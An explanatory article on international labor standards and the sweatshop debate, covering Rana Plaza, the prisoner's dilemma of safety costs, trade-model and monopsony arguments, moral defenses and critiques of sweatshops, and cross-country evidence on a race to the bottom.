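# International labor standards and the attempts to end sweatshop competition

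## Why countries fear to raise labor standards alone

International labor standards are rules on how employers may treat workers, written to apply in more than one country. Governments put them into laws, treaties and trade agreements, and companies put them into codes for their suppliers. In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) trace the case for making such rules international to the French statesman Jacques Necker. He outlined in 1788 how a country that treats its workers better raises its own costs and may lose customers to its rivals. The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and unions have negotiated labor treaties since 1919, shared this worry. Their preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* calls a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions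 "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs.

### Sweatshops and standards

The word "sweatshop" comes from subcontracting. In the American clothing trade of the 1880s and 1890s, a middleman took a contract for a batch of garments, paid other people to sew them, and kept the difference, so he earned more by paying them less. People spoke of this margin as "sweated" from the workers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *"Sweatshops" in the U.S.* (1988) that a New York cloak maker of the period earned about $9 for a six-day week of 14- or 15-hour days. GAO found no definition of a sweatshop in federal law, so it defined one as a business that regularly violates both wage or child labor laws and safety or health laws.

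That definition works where the laws are decent. But where the law allows a 15-hour day or doesn't regulate fire exits, a factory can obey every rule and still be what most people mean by a sweatshop. International standards are an attempt to provide a measure that doesn't depend on each country's laws.

Labor standards come in two broad kinds. Core labor standards are the rights that the ILO calls fundamental, which include freedom of association (workers' right to form and join unions of their choice), collective bargaining, and freedom from forced labor, child labor and discrimination. The ILO's members listed these in a 1998 declaration and added a safe and healthy working environment in June 2022. Politakis (2022) explains in *The Recognition of Occupational Safety and Health as a Fundamental Principle* that all 187 member states must respect these principles because they are members,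 even if they have not ratified the underlying treaties.

Other standards, such as minimum wages, pensions, paid holidays and maternity leave, set a cost directly. Luce (2005), in *The case for international labour standards*, describes the difference as one between processes and outcomes. A right to organize determines who may bargain over pay, whereas a minimum wage determines part of the result. Governments can ban forced labor at any level of income, but a single world minimum wage could deprive poor countries of low wages, which are much of what they have to offer buyers. Heintz (2002), in *Global Labor Standards*, reports the objection from economists such as Jagdish Bhagwati that rich countries' calls for higher standards are disguised protectionism, and the related argument that a badly paid factory job may still be better than a poor family's other options. Both objections apply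 most strongly to standards that set a cost.

Safety is hard to classify as either a right or a standard that can vary between countries. Luce thought that fire extinguishers and bathroom breaks might count as rights, while safety goggles might be a standard that varies. The ILO has since moved the whole subject into the core, but a sound building still costs money. Governments clearly had this in mind in 2022, when many wanted an assurance that the new principle would not add conditions to trade agreements they had already signed. The ILO's conference adopted a saving clause to give them that assurance, though Politakis, the ILO's legal adviser, considered the fear largely exaggerated.

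Weak protection of core rights does not always make production in a country cheaper, either. *Core Labor Standards and Competitiveness* argues that where firms compete freely for customers, union rights are likely to raise productivity and output, and that employers who abuse their power over workers make a country less competitive. In the extreme case, called monopsony, an employer has enough power to set the wage. Such an employer holds pay down by hiring fewer people, so a modest wage floor can raise both pay and employment.

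### Ten cents on a shirt

Suppose two countries, A and B, sew the same shirt and sell it for $5.00. A safe building, with fire exits and sound columns, adds 10 cents per shirt. Foreign buyers want ten million shirts a year and split their orders evenly when prices are equal. Suppose also that if one country charges 10 cents more, buyers move four million of its five million shirts to the other. The table shows each country's yearly sales minus the cost of any safe buildings.

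| | B does not pay | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A does not pay | A $25 million, B $25 million; no building is safe | A $45 million, B $5 million; only B's buildings are safe |
| A pays | A $5 million, B $45 million; only A's buildings are safe | A $25 million, B $25 million; all buildings are safe |

If neither country pays for safer buildings, each sells five million shirts and the workers bear the risk. If only A pays, it sells one million shirts at $5.10 and B sells nine million at $5.00. If both pay, each sells five million at $5.10 and earns an extra $500,000, which covers the cost of its buildings. Buyers then bear the whole cost by paying 2 percent more per shirt.

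If B does not pay for safe buildings, A loses $20 million in sales by paying. If B does pay, A gains $20 million by holding back. A's government therefore holds back either way, and B's does the same. Both countries end up in the unsafe corner of the table, although they would sell just as much in the safe one. Heintz calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had held back. Safe buildings would cost each country half a million dollars, but each government fears losing $20 million in orders.

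Ten cents is close to a real estimate. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,132 people. The Worker Rights Consortium, a labor rights monitoring group in Washington, estimated that bringing Bangladesh's 5,000 factories up to Western safety standards would cost $600,000 per factory, or $3 billion in total. Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Apologetics* spreads that sum over five years and seven billion garments a year, or 8.6 cents a garment. Quartz's *It would only add 25 cents to clothing prices* cautions that the figures come from a single source outside the retail trade. In the same article, the consortium's Scott Nova calculated that shoppers would pay 25 to 30 cents more if retailers added the full cost and their usual markups to Bangladeshi clothes alone, and a penny or two more if they spread it over everything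 they sell.

Buyers face the same problem as governments. According to Quartz, Walmart, Gap and H&M had refused to sign a safety plan that unions proposed after a fire killed 112 Bangladeshi workers in November 2012, saying it was "not financially feasible". Kimberly Ann Elliott, an economist at the Center for Global Development, saw this as a collective action problem in which no buyer wants to raise the price it pays if its competitors will not. Factory owners have little room to absorb the cost themselves. Carrier Management (2013) quotes a jeans maker in Dhaka who wanted 90 cents a pair for his costs and 26 cents of profit, and warned that for less he would have to compromise on safety. An extra cost of ten cents a pair would take more than a third of that profit.

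The example assumes that buyers will move most of their orders to save 2 percent. Delivery times, quality, tariffs and habit may keep those orders where they are. Heintz accepts that better standards usually raise labor costs but treats the loss of jobs as an empirical question. He also presents the argument that better treatment pays for itself through effort and cooperation, along with the objection that employers would then provide it voluntarily. He suggests that employers may look only at the short term, or that the gains may continue past the point where further improvement is worth the money to the individual firm.

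### Race to the bottom, regulatory chill and displacement

People often use these terms as if they meant the same thing. In the shirt example they are different moves on the table.

In a race to the bottom, one country's lower standards lead its competitors to lower theirs. For example, countries A and B both start with safe buildings and sell shirts at $5.10. B stops enforcing its building code, sells at $5.00 and takes A's orders. A then drops its own code to win them back. Conditions are then worse in both countries, and an observer with good records could date each step.

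Regulatory chill occurs when countries leave their standards unchanged because each fears to raise them alone. For example, two countries may both have unsafe buildings and governments that would like to act, but neither government does. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, who found no evidence that export competition had set off a race to the bottom, quote an earlier judgment that nobody can prove a chill because that would mean hearing "the bell that does not ring". They propose an indirect test. If countries raise their standards when their competitors do, the competitors' inaction probably explains some of the cases in which standards did not rise.

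Displacement is the move of production or jobs to places, firms or sectors that a standard does not reach. Here A has acted alone. Its factories obey its law, but production of four million shirts has moved to B, so nine million of the ten million shirts still come from unsafe buildings, even though no government has lowered its standards. Displacement can also happen within a country. Heintz points out that stricter rules for registered factories can push sewing into the informal sector, the workshops and homes where costs are lower because no one enforces the labor law.

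Fear that jobs will move abroad can deter a country from raising labor standards even if few jobs would have left. The American Prospect, a magazine that argued for universal standards, gives two examples. Malaysia found that it could do little to impose standards at home because investors might leave for more pliable countries. Mexico resisted a labor agreement alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement partly because higher costs might send jobs to Guatemala, the Caribbean and Asia. These accounts describe what the governments expected and don't measure how many jobs would have left.

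### The instruments and three tests

Governments, unions and companies have tried six main ways out of the unsafe corner.

- A treaty commits the states that ratify it to a common minimum in their own law; the ILO calls its treaties conventions.
- A trade preference is a lower tariff that an importing country grants to poorer countries and can withdraw, and the United States has tied its own to labor rights since 1984.
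- A labor clause, or "social clause" in older texts, is a condition on labor rights in a trade law or trade agreement; Politakis counts labor provisions in almost a third of the 353 free trade agreements then in force.
- An import ban lets customs officers stop goods at the border because of how workers made them, most often under forced labor.
- A private code is a company's own list of minimum conditions for its suppliers, which it commonly checks by social audit, an inspection that the factory or its buyer usually pays for.
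- A binding factory agreement is an enforceable contract between buyers and worker organizations, often with worker-led monitoring, in which those organizations help to run the inspections and the complaint system.

Under a treaty, countries A and B raise their standards together. Tariffs and bans reduce what B can gain by keeping its costs low. A factory agreement can cover the extra ten cents directly. *To Make Factories Abroad Safe, Buyers Must Raise Prices*, a commentary on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a Bangladeshi safety plan that would have obliged brands to pay factories enough to cover the repairs.

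Three tests apply to each of these instruments: whether employers complied, whether workers were better off, and whether production moved. Luce proposes similar criteria, asking whether standards improve the lives of the workers they cover and whether they do unexpected harm. An instrument can pass one test and fail another. The owner of a shirt factory may comply by putting in the fire exits but recover the ten cents by cutting wages, so that it is doubtful the workers gain. Or every remaining factory in A may be safe because the unsafe ones closed and their orders went to B. Even compliance is hard to observe, since employers hide violations. GAO's investigators knew of no acceptable way to count sweatshops, so they had to rely largely on the opinions of officials. Of 53 federal officials, 40 called sweatshops a serious problem in at least one local industry.

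### How researchers look for an effect

Garment jobs rise and fall for many reasons, so the number of jobs after a new safety law is, by itself, weak evidence of the law's effect. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In the best-known example, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger studied a minimum wage increase. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in the two states in February and November of that year (*Life Sequence Transformer*, 2025). According to Luce, they found that employers did not automatically cut jobs, and that small price rises and higher productivity seem to have helped cover the cost.

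The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the new rule both groups would have changed alike, which nobody can observe. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) adds that the assumption usually cannot hold on two scales at once. Suppose country A passes a safety law and its garment jobs fall from 200,000 to 192,000, while those of a neighbor without the law fall from 100,000 to 95,000. A lost 3,000 more jobs than its neighbor, but it lost only 4 percent of its jobs while the neighbor lost 5 percent, so in percentage terms the law appears to have saved jobs.

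Displacement also distorts the comparison group. If the law moves 2,000 jobs from A to the neighbor, the estimated loss is 4,000, because the method adds the neighbor's gain to A's loss.

Researchers use synthetic control when one country or state changed and no single neighbor resembles it. They build a weighted mix of unaffected places, perhaps half of one country, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third, choosing weights that make the mix closely track the real country in the years before the event. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two afterwards. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) called the technique arguably the most important innovation in policy evaluation in fifteen years. It still leaves many choices to the researcher. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, note that the two most popular software packages weigh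 background characteristics differently by default. In their worked example, one characteristic carries 28, 46 or 25 percent of the total weight, depending only on which category of another variable the researcher leaves out. They concluded from simulations that a close match before the event does not reliably show which version to believe. The technique also assumes that the event did not affect the comparison places, so displacement can bias its estimates too.

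For many episodes there are no such data, only case histories. A good case history can establish who did what and in which order, what the people involved believed, and how a factory changed. It can prove that something is possible, but not what would have happened otherwise or how often the same measure fails elsewhere. Writers also tend to choose disasters and successes over uneventful cases. In Bangladesh, for example, several pressures arrived almost together after the Rana Plaza collapse. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States suspended the country's trade preference in June 2013, and Bangladesh signed a labor rights compact with the European Union in July. Nearly 250 brands and retailers joined one of two factory safety programs. Five years after the collapse, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights judged that safety had improved overall, but the history alone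 cannot show how much each pressure contributed.

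## What theory says about competition and sweatshops

Suppose countries A and B leave their shirt factories unsafe because each expects to lose orders if it alone makes them safer. This example leaves out that trade can make workers richer and that new exporters keep entering the market. Economists who include both in their models reach different conclusions for different countries.

### Opening to trade, and the rivals who follow

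In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2023) model a world in which every product takes many tasks and companies place each task wherever it costs least. Workers care about pay and about conditions such as clean bathrooms, breaks and safety. The model covers only improvements that reduce the employer's output, because employers don't need to be forced to make improvements that pay for themselves, as better lighting sometimes does.

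In a country closed to trade, working conditions that make labor 10 percent less productive also cut workers' incomes by 10 percent. Employers compete for workers, so they already offer the mix of pay and conditions that workers prefer at that cost. The government therefore has no reason to intervene.

Trade raises standards in two ways. Specialization raises wages, and better-paid workers want more of their compensation in the form of decent conditions. A stricter standard also makes a country's labor scarcer on the world market, which raises the price of its exports, so foreigners pay part of the cost. If each country is best at different tasks, a standard that reduces productivity by 10 percent lowers wages by 10 percent times ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. Here N is the number of trading countries, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one country's labor can replace another's. With ρ at 0.5, wages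 fall by 7.5 percent when two countries trade and by 5.5 percent when ten do. Governments respond by setting stricter standards than employers would choose. In the model, these standards are stricter than is efficient because each government shifts part of the cost to other countries.

The result changes when many poor countries can do exactly the same tasks for one rich country. The first poor country to open gains as before. Each country that opens later lowers the first one's wages and makes it harder to pass on the cost of a standard, because companies can move the work to another poor country. If ρ is still 0.5 and the rich country earns half the income, the same standard lowers wages by 7.5 percent with one poor country in the chain and by 9.5 percent with five. As more join, pay and conditions fall back toward their pre-trade level, though never below it. People in such a country would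 see its standards fall and could reasonably call this a race to the bottom, even though conditions would still be better than without trade.

Mexico may have experienced both effects within a few years. The model implies that its trade agreement with the United States and Canada should have improved Mexican standards, and that China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) should have worsened them. Im and McLaren say that nobody can prove causation here. They also cite a study of South Korea, which found that after minimum wages rose suddenly in 2017 and 2018, Korean firms with foreign affiliates moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia. The clothing industry also has many similar host countries. According to Anner (2021), some scholars called China the bottom of the "race to the bottom" after it joined the WTO in 2001. Bangladesh later seemed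 to take its place, with wages of $39 a month, the lowest among major clothing exporters.

Bargaining rights are more fragile. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) models a company that first pays to set up in a country and then bargains with its workers over the profit. Cheaper transport does not change how strong a government makes those workers' rights, because it increases the profit to be shared and the loss from deterring companies in the same proportion. But when a great many similar countries compete to host companies, a country that strengthens rights slightly loses almost every company to the others, so rights shrink toward zero. In the model, bargaining rights serve only to move income from foreign companies to local workers, so a closed economy has no reason to have them. Im and McLaren also took a preliminary look at the data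 and found little sign that globalization had strengthened or weakened labor rights.

Both models assume that governments act for their citizens. If a government serves factory owners instead, standards can stay above the level it would have chosen without trade and still protect workers poorly.

### Large exporters and small ones

Chau and Kanbur (2001) argue in *The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom* that poor countries' standards depend mainly on competition with one another. They use the example of soccer balls. In the 1990s the United States made none and imported nearly all of them from Pakistan, China, Indonesia, India and Thailand. If one of the five lost orders by raising its standards, another poor country would probably pick them up.

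In one model, a high labor standard helps workers directly but reduces output. A small exporting country cannot affect the world price, so the high standard would reduce its sales without raising the price it receives, and it always keeps the low standard. When a large exporting country produces less, the world price rises, so it earns more on each unit it still sells. A large exporter therefore has more reason than a small one to adopt the high standard.

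Whether one large exporter's reform encourages another to reform depends on how buyers respond to price. Suppose exporters sell 80 million balls in total, and each of the two largest would make 10 million fewer under a high standard. The table shows the price under two kinds of demand.

| Balls sold | Price if it rises in a straight line | Price if buyers spend a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million: neither large exporter has the high standard | $2.00 | $2.10 |
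| 70 million: one has it | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| 60 million: both have it | $4.00 | $2.80 |

In the model, a country's reason to reform depends on the percentage change in price. In the middle column, the first country to reform raises the price by 50 percent and the second by only 33 percent, so one country's reform weakens the other's reason to follow. In the right-hand column, the increases are 14 and 17 percent, so one country's reform strengthens the other's reason to follow. Economists call standards substitutes when one country's reform discourages others from reforming, and complements when it encourages them.

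The distinction affects whether a treaty needs penalties. When standards are complements, each of two large exporters may want the high standard only if the other has it. Both can be stuck with low standards simply because neither trusts the other to raise its own. An agreement would then more or less enforce itself, because neither gains by going back once both have raised their standards. In the shirt example, a country always gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test for regulatory chill, whether countries raise standards when their competitors do, is in effect a test for complements.

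Rich countries' tariffs can either support or weaken labor standards in exporting countries. A fixed tariff makes extra sales worth less, so exporters have less reason to undercut each other on standards. But if an importing country sets its tariff after seeing the exporters' standards, it will use the tariff to take back the price increase that higher standards would bring, which leaves exporters little reason to reform. Chau and Kanbur consider the second case more realistic and conclude that rich countries' protectionism undermines poor countries' standards.

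### Could trade rules remove the temptation?

Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger (2002), in *It's a Question of Market Access*, blame the pressure on labor standards more on gaps in the trade rules than on low foreign standards. When WTO members agree to cut tariffs, each promises foreign sellers better access to its market. Suppose a country has promised to charge no more than $1.00 on an imported shirt. It can't raise the tariff above that without compensating its partners, but it can scrap a safety rule that costs its own shirtmakers 10 cents a shirt, which hurts foreign sellers in much the same way. The temptation to do this can start a race to the bottom. A country that wants to introduce such a rule may never do so, because its producers would lose sales to imports and it couldn't raise the tariff to make up for that.

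Bagwell and Staiger (2001), in *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, argue that modest changes to the WTO's rules could in principle make standards efficient while giving governments more freedom. They propose letting a country's tariff change with its labor standards. A country that added the safety rule could raise its tariff by up to 10 cents, just enough to keep imports where they were, and one that scrapped the rule would have to lower its tariff. Foreign sellers would keep the access they had bargained for, and the country would bear the consequences of its choice. Members can already complain when a partner's lawful measure reduces the value of a tariff promise, and Bagwell and colleagues think such complaints could cover relaxed labor standards. A government that lost such a case would owe an adjustment but wouldn't have to restore the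 old rule.

But sweatshop goods are mostly exports, and this approach is hardest to apply when countries compete to sell to a third. Country A could pay its factories a 10-cent subsidy for every shirt made in a safe building. Its shirt price would stay the same and it would lose no orders, so the government would only have to decide whether safety was worth the subsidy's $500,000 cost. But the WTO restricts export subsidies, and some poor governments couldn't afford them. As a fallback, Bagwell and colleagues suggest that the importing country lower its tariff when the exporter raises its standard, much as a trade preference with labor conditions does.

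Some theorists are wary of exporters agreeing to raise standards together, because customers in the importing country would pay more. This ignores any concern those customers may have about how the goods were made. Staiger and Sykes (2009), in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, point to another gap between theory and practice: theorists warn of a race to the bottom, while WTO disputes center on rules that a trading partner considers too strict.

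### The case for leaving sweatshops alone

If a country or its customers could impose a standard, would the workers be better off? *In Praise of Cheap Labor* (Krugman, 1997) begins with Smokey Mountain, a garbage dump in Manila where thousands of people picked through scrap because the $10 or so a family could clear in a day was better than their alternatives. Krugman argues that factories in such countries pay little because they need to offer only slightly more than the next best job. But as the factories grow, they draw people off the land, and rural wages rise. The pool of unemployed people in the cities then shrinks, and urban wages rise too. In Indonesia, average food intake rose from under 2,100 calories a day in 1970 to over 2,800.

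Krugman argues that imposed standards would at best help a small group of factory workers and do nothing for the peasants and scavengers who make up most of the population. At worst, he argues, they would take away the cheap labor that lets poor countries compete with rich ones, and growth would stop. In a later column, *Tariffs and Poverty Around the World*, he writes that the argument has become stronger because Bangladesh is now about four times as rich as it was in the 1980s, when its clothing exports began to rise.

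That record supports factory jobs, but it doesn't show that they had to be dangerous. In the same column, Krugman says that sewing clothes in the United States would not be economically feasible at any tariff, which weakens one of his own fears. If he is right, spending ten cents on a safe building is unlikely to send the work back there. The work might still move to another poor country, which is the danger that Im and McLaren describe.

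In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2007) turns the economists' defense of sweatshops into a moral argument. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even if their options are bad. Their choice is strong evidence that they consider the job their best option, and therefore that losing it would harm them. The choice is also plausibly free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy, their right to run their own lives. Harming people and violating their autonomy are wrong, other things being equal, so taking the job away is too.

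Zwolinski argues that other people can still learn from a choice made under pressure what would make things worse for the person choosing. He is answering the objection that desperate people don't really choose. In his example, a kidnapper asks his captive which of two meals she wants and then gives her the other one. She isn't free, but he wrongs her again by ignoring her preference.

He objects to laws, import bans and boycotts that eliminate sweatshop jobs, and to voluntary industry codes if they are likely to cost workers their jobs. He doesn't claim that the worker's consent makes the employer's conduct good, or even permissible. In his view, anyone may try to talk workers out of a bad job, or open a better factory and compete for them.

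### What the choice does not settle

A woman who takes a job in a factory without a fire exit shows that she prefers it to farm work or unemployment, but not that she prefers it to the same job with a fire exit and slightly lower pay, because nobody offered her that. She also can't weigh a danger she doesn't know about, and few people who worked in Rana Plaza could have judged the strength of its columns. Verkerke (2015), writing about American labor law, notes that the standard argument against regulation holds only if workers know reasonably well what a job involves and can move freely between employers.

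Governments also influence workers' options. Dissent's *What economists think about sweatshops* (1997) argued in reply to Krugman that suppressing workers' rights keeps workers poor. Where police break up unions, low pay results partly from policy, and a standard that protects organizing doesn't ban any job that workers have chosen. Such a standard might still make investors leave, so Krugman's concern about growth remains.

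Following Kant, the philosophers Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie argue that a business must treat workers as people with dignity and not merely as a means to profit. They conclude that companies owe the workers who make their goods safe conditions and a living wage, even if those workers would accept less, and that companies can afford to provide both. Defenders of sweatshops reply that some companies may be able to pay more without cutting jobs, but that this doesn't prove all of them can. They also doubt that fulfilling this duty respects workers if it leaves them unemployed.

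A more radical reply accepts all of the economics. According to Sollars and Englander's *Sweatshops* (2018), the philosopher Joshua Preiss argued that the defense of sweatshops fails even if the jobs help workers. He relied on a Kantian republican view, in which it matters whether people live under someone else's arbitrary power as well as how well off they are. Sollars and Englander think that the critics misread the economic research and drew conclusions their moral premises don't support. Evidence about jobs can't settle this part of the dispute, because a worker may be richer and still be subject to a foreman's arbitrary power.

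### A wage floor when one factory sets the wage

Krugman's warning about lost jobs assumes that employers compete for workers. Suppose a town has only one factory. To attract L workers, it must pay each of them a monthly wage of w = 40 + 0.5L dollars, because the first few people will come for little more than $40 and later ones want more. The last worker it hires adds 100 − 0.5L dollars to its monthly income, before subtracting wages.

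With 40 workers the wage is $60. A 41st worker would want $60.50, and the factory would have to pay the other 40 an extra 50 cents each. Hiring her would cost $80.50, but she would add only about $80, so the factory stops at 40. The total wage bill is 40L + 0.5L², and one more worker raises it by 40 + L. Setting this equal to the amount that worker adds, 100 − 0.5L, gives L = 40, at which point the last worker adds $80 a month and earns $60.

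Now the government sets a minimum wage of $70. Up to 60 people will work for that, and hiring one more no longer means raising everyone else's pay. The factory hires until the last worker adds just $70, which happens at 60 workers, so pay and employment both rise.

| Wage floor | Monthly wage | People willing to work | Workers hired | Left for the factory after wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | 40 | 40 | $1,200 |
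| $70 | $70 | 60 | 60 | $900 |
| $80 | $80 | 80 | 40 | $400 |
| $90 | $90 | 100 | 20 | $100 |

With a wage floor of $80, the factory employs as many people as it did without one, and each earns $20 more. A $90 floor eliminates half of the original jobs. Regulation therefore need not harm workers if the floor is modest. A $70 floor forbids contracts at $60, but none of the 40 workers would still want one.

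Factories may have this kind of power for reasons other than distance. Im and McLaren mention a model by Nancy Chau in which harsh conditions persist even though they reduce productivity and make workers worse off. They make it hard to look for another job, so fewer workers quit. In Krugman's account of growth, by contrast, new factories should end a single employer's power by bidding for the same workers. In *The Ethical and Economic Case for Sweatshop Labor*, Powell and Zwolinski (2012) distinguish the parts of their defense of sweatshops that require competitive markets from those that don't.

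Monopsony also doesn't stop a factory from leaving. Suppose the owner could make $1,000 a month by moving the machines to another country. He stays if there is no wage floor, because he makes $1,200 where he is, but the $70 floor would reduce that to $900, so he would leave and all 40 jobs would go with him. Officials setting the floor also don't know the two formulas, and a rate that creates jobs in one town may destroy them in the next.

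### When some workers gain and others lose

Suppose many factories in that town compete for the same workers, bidding the wage up to $70 and hiring 60 people. A floor of $80 cuts employment to 40, as Krugman would expect. But the 40 who remain earn $10 more each, or $400 in total. The lowest wages the original 60 would have accepted range from $40 to $70 and average $55. If the factories choose at random whom to dismiss, the 20 dismissed workers lose an average of about $15 each, or $300 in total. Workers as a group gain $100, but they would lose if the factories dismissed more than 24 people.

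Michael Kates and Mathew Coakley used this kind of reasoning against Powell and Zwolinski. They argued that a regulation that eliminates some jobs may not harm sweatshop workers overall, because those who keep their jobs may gain more than the others lose. Sollars and Englander have doubts about the argument but grant its logical point.

Powell (2018), in *Sweatshop Regulation*, replies that Coakley and Kates looked only at the short run and drastically understated even the short-run damage because their economics was faulty. Over several years, a factory with thinner profits may not expand. The people it would have hired aren't counted among the dismissed, and they may be poorer than anyone who works there now. Adding up dollars also hides who bears the loss. Fifteen dollars may matter more to someone who has to go back to scavenging than ten dollars does to someone who still has a job.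 Powell concludes that reasonable measures of workers' welfare support the case against regulation. His reply depends on how fast regulated factories stop growing, which a single month's figures don't measure.

### The facts in dispute

Krugman's and Powell's arguments hold only if a small extra cost drives away many orders, people who lose factory jobs end up in much worse work, and factory growth raises pay for people outside the factories. The argument from workers' choices also depends on workers knowing the risks they accept. It is weakest for hidden dangers, such as a badly built column, and stronger for long hours, which every worker can count.

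The argument for a wage floor depends on two conditions: employers pay workers well below the value of what they produce, and those employers can't easily relocate. Coakley and Kates's argument doesn't require that gap in pay if job losses are small. The duties Arnold and Bowie assign to companies don't depend on the effect on employment, but their claim that companies can afford a living wage depends on the companies' profit margins.

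Both sides' arguments also depend on where buyers place their orders. If five poor countries sew the same shirt and only one has to pay for safe buildings, buyers can order more cheaply from the other four. If all five have to pay, buyers must pay the extra 2 percent, buy fewer shirts or find a sixth country.

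## What statistics across countries show about a race to the bottom

If countries undercut one another on labor standards, a country's treatment of workers should worsen after its competitors' treatment does. Until the mid-2000s researchers had no good way to check this, because nobody had measured respect for workers' rights year by year across many countries. Researchers now have such measures for about 140 countries but disagree about how to interpret them.

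### How a country gets its score

The best-known index of labor rights violations comes from the political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno and covers 1985 to 2002. For each country and year, they read the US State Department's human rights report, the findings of two ILO committees and a survey by an international union confederation. They looked for 37 kinds of violation of the rights to organize, bargain and strike. Of these, 21 concern the law, such as a ban on unions, and 16 concern practice, such as firing workers for joining one.

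According to *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009), a country loses 10 points on the index for a general ban on unions, 2 for the murder of union organizers, and 1.5 for dismissals for union activity. If employers in one country fire union members and try to take over unions (another 1.5), and someone kills an organizer, the country loses 5 points for practices. If ten more organizers are killed that year, it loses no more points, because the index records only whether each kind of violation occurred.

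Labor laws and labor practices are only weakly correlated, at 0.2 to 0.3. The index also leaves out wages, hours and building safety, so the weak columns at Rana Plaza would not have lowered Bangladesh's score. It also depends on what people report. Greenhill and colleagues found lower scores in the richer developing countries, possibly because violations there are more likely to be reported.

A second dataset, WorkR, grades union rights in practice from 0 (no protection) to 4 (full protection). It is cruder but includes more recent years.

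### Testing whether one country follows another

Researchers test for a race to the bottom with spatial regression, a method that estimates how much one country's score moves with the scores of countries "near" it. "Near" can mean economically close, and the researcher decides how to measure closeness.

Suppose country A has three competitors with scores of 20, 25 and 30. The researcher weights the scores by the size of each economy, at 50, 30 and 20 percent, which gives an average of 23.5. The largest competitor then starts jailing strikers and other union members, and its score drops from 20 to 16, so the average falls by 2 points. If the regression coefficient is 0.4, A's own score should fall by 0.8 points.

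A positive coefficient doesn't prove that A is reacting to its competitors, because they may be reacting to A. Researchers try to deal with this by using only the part of the competitors' scores that is explained by the competitors' own characteristics, such as how democratic they are or whether the left is in power. The coefficient may also be positive because scores fell everywhere at once for a common reason, such as more thorough reporting of violations. This second problem is harder to solve, and much of the dispute is about it.

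### Evidence for a race

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's labor standards fell when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, and it was strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

An earlier draft, Davies and Vadlamannati's *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), used a slightly larger sample of 148 countries. The table shows the draft's estimates of how many points a country's score fell when the average score of the other countries fell by one point. The lower two rows divide the countries at the median score and count only competitors from the same half.

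| | All labor rights | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.13 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Countries with weak standards | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.20 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Countries with strong standards | 0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.10 (weak evidence) | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |

For all countries together, a fall of 2.4 points (one standard deviation) in other countries' scores lowered a country's own score by about one point, or 3.8 percent of the average. The pattern makes political sense because repealing a labor law attracts criticism from abroad, while very little follows when an inspector stops visiting factories.

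By itself, the coefficient of 0.41 on other countries' scores would fit a race to the top equally well. Davies and Vadlamannati call it a race to the bottom because scores were falling over the period, but that general fall is also the main reason to doubt their reading. Adding other countries' scores to the model changes the trend from a fall of 0.29 points a year to a rise of 0.10, so the competitors' average has absorbed the whole common decline, whatever its cause. The estimates also imply, implausibly, that if every country lost a point in one year, the loss would grow by about 27 percent every year after that. This follows from combining the 0.41 with the coefficient of 0.75 on a country's own score a year earlier.

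The usual way to account for events that affect all countries at once is to allow for a separate shock in each year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did so, the coefficient went from 0.41 to −5.8, which would mean that countries sharply improve when others decline. They consider this an artifact of the method, because the average for each country leaves out that country, so countries with strong rights always face a slightly lower average than countries with weak ones. They are probably right that the −5.8 is meaningless, but their own result then depends on the assumption that a straight-line trend captures everything that affected all countries at once.

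Their best reply is that a common decline alone wouldn't produce two of the differences they found. Laws and practices declined together, but only practices consistently followed those of other countries. Countries with weak and strong standards had similar trends but very different coefficients.

### Evidence against one

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that earlier researchers reached their conclusion too soon, and make five criticisms of those researchers' test designs.

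In a race to the bottom, countries lower their labor standards in response to declines in their competitors' standards. Earlier studies analyzed declines and improvements together, so Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used only cases in which competitors' standards had, on balance, worsened since the year before.

To identify which countries compete with each other, an earlier study had sorted exports into ten broad categories. One category included both cork products and steel, so the study could treat a cork exporter as a competitor of a steel exporter. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used narrower categories and took account of how much each country exports, because a small exporter such as Cambodia has more reason to watch China than the reverse.

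Their fourth criticism is that researchers commonly make each country's weights add up to one. This assumes that every country faces the same total pressure from competition, although South Korea is far more exposed to world markets than North Korea. The last problem is that countries influence each other in both directions, which they addressed in two ways.

They applied their method to 137 countries in Mosley's data and 144 in WorkR, which together cover 1985 to 2010. The effect of competitors' decline was 0.004 in Mosley's data (standard error 0.025) and −0.025 in WorkR (standard error 0.060). Neither differs detectably from zero. The result was the same for poor and middle-income countries alone, and for countries that were not democracies. These figures can't be compared with the 0.41 above because the weights are on a different scale.

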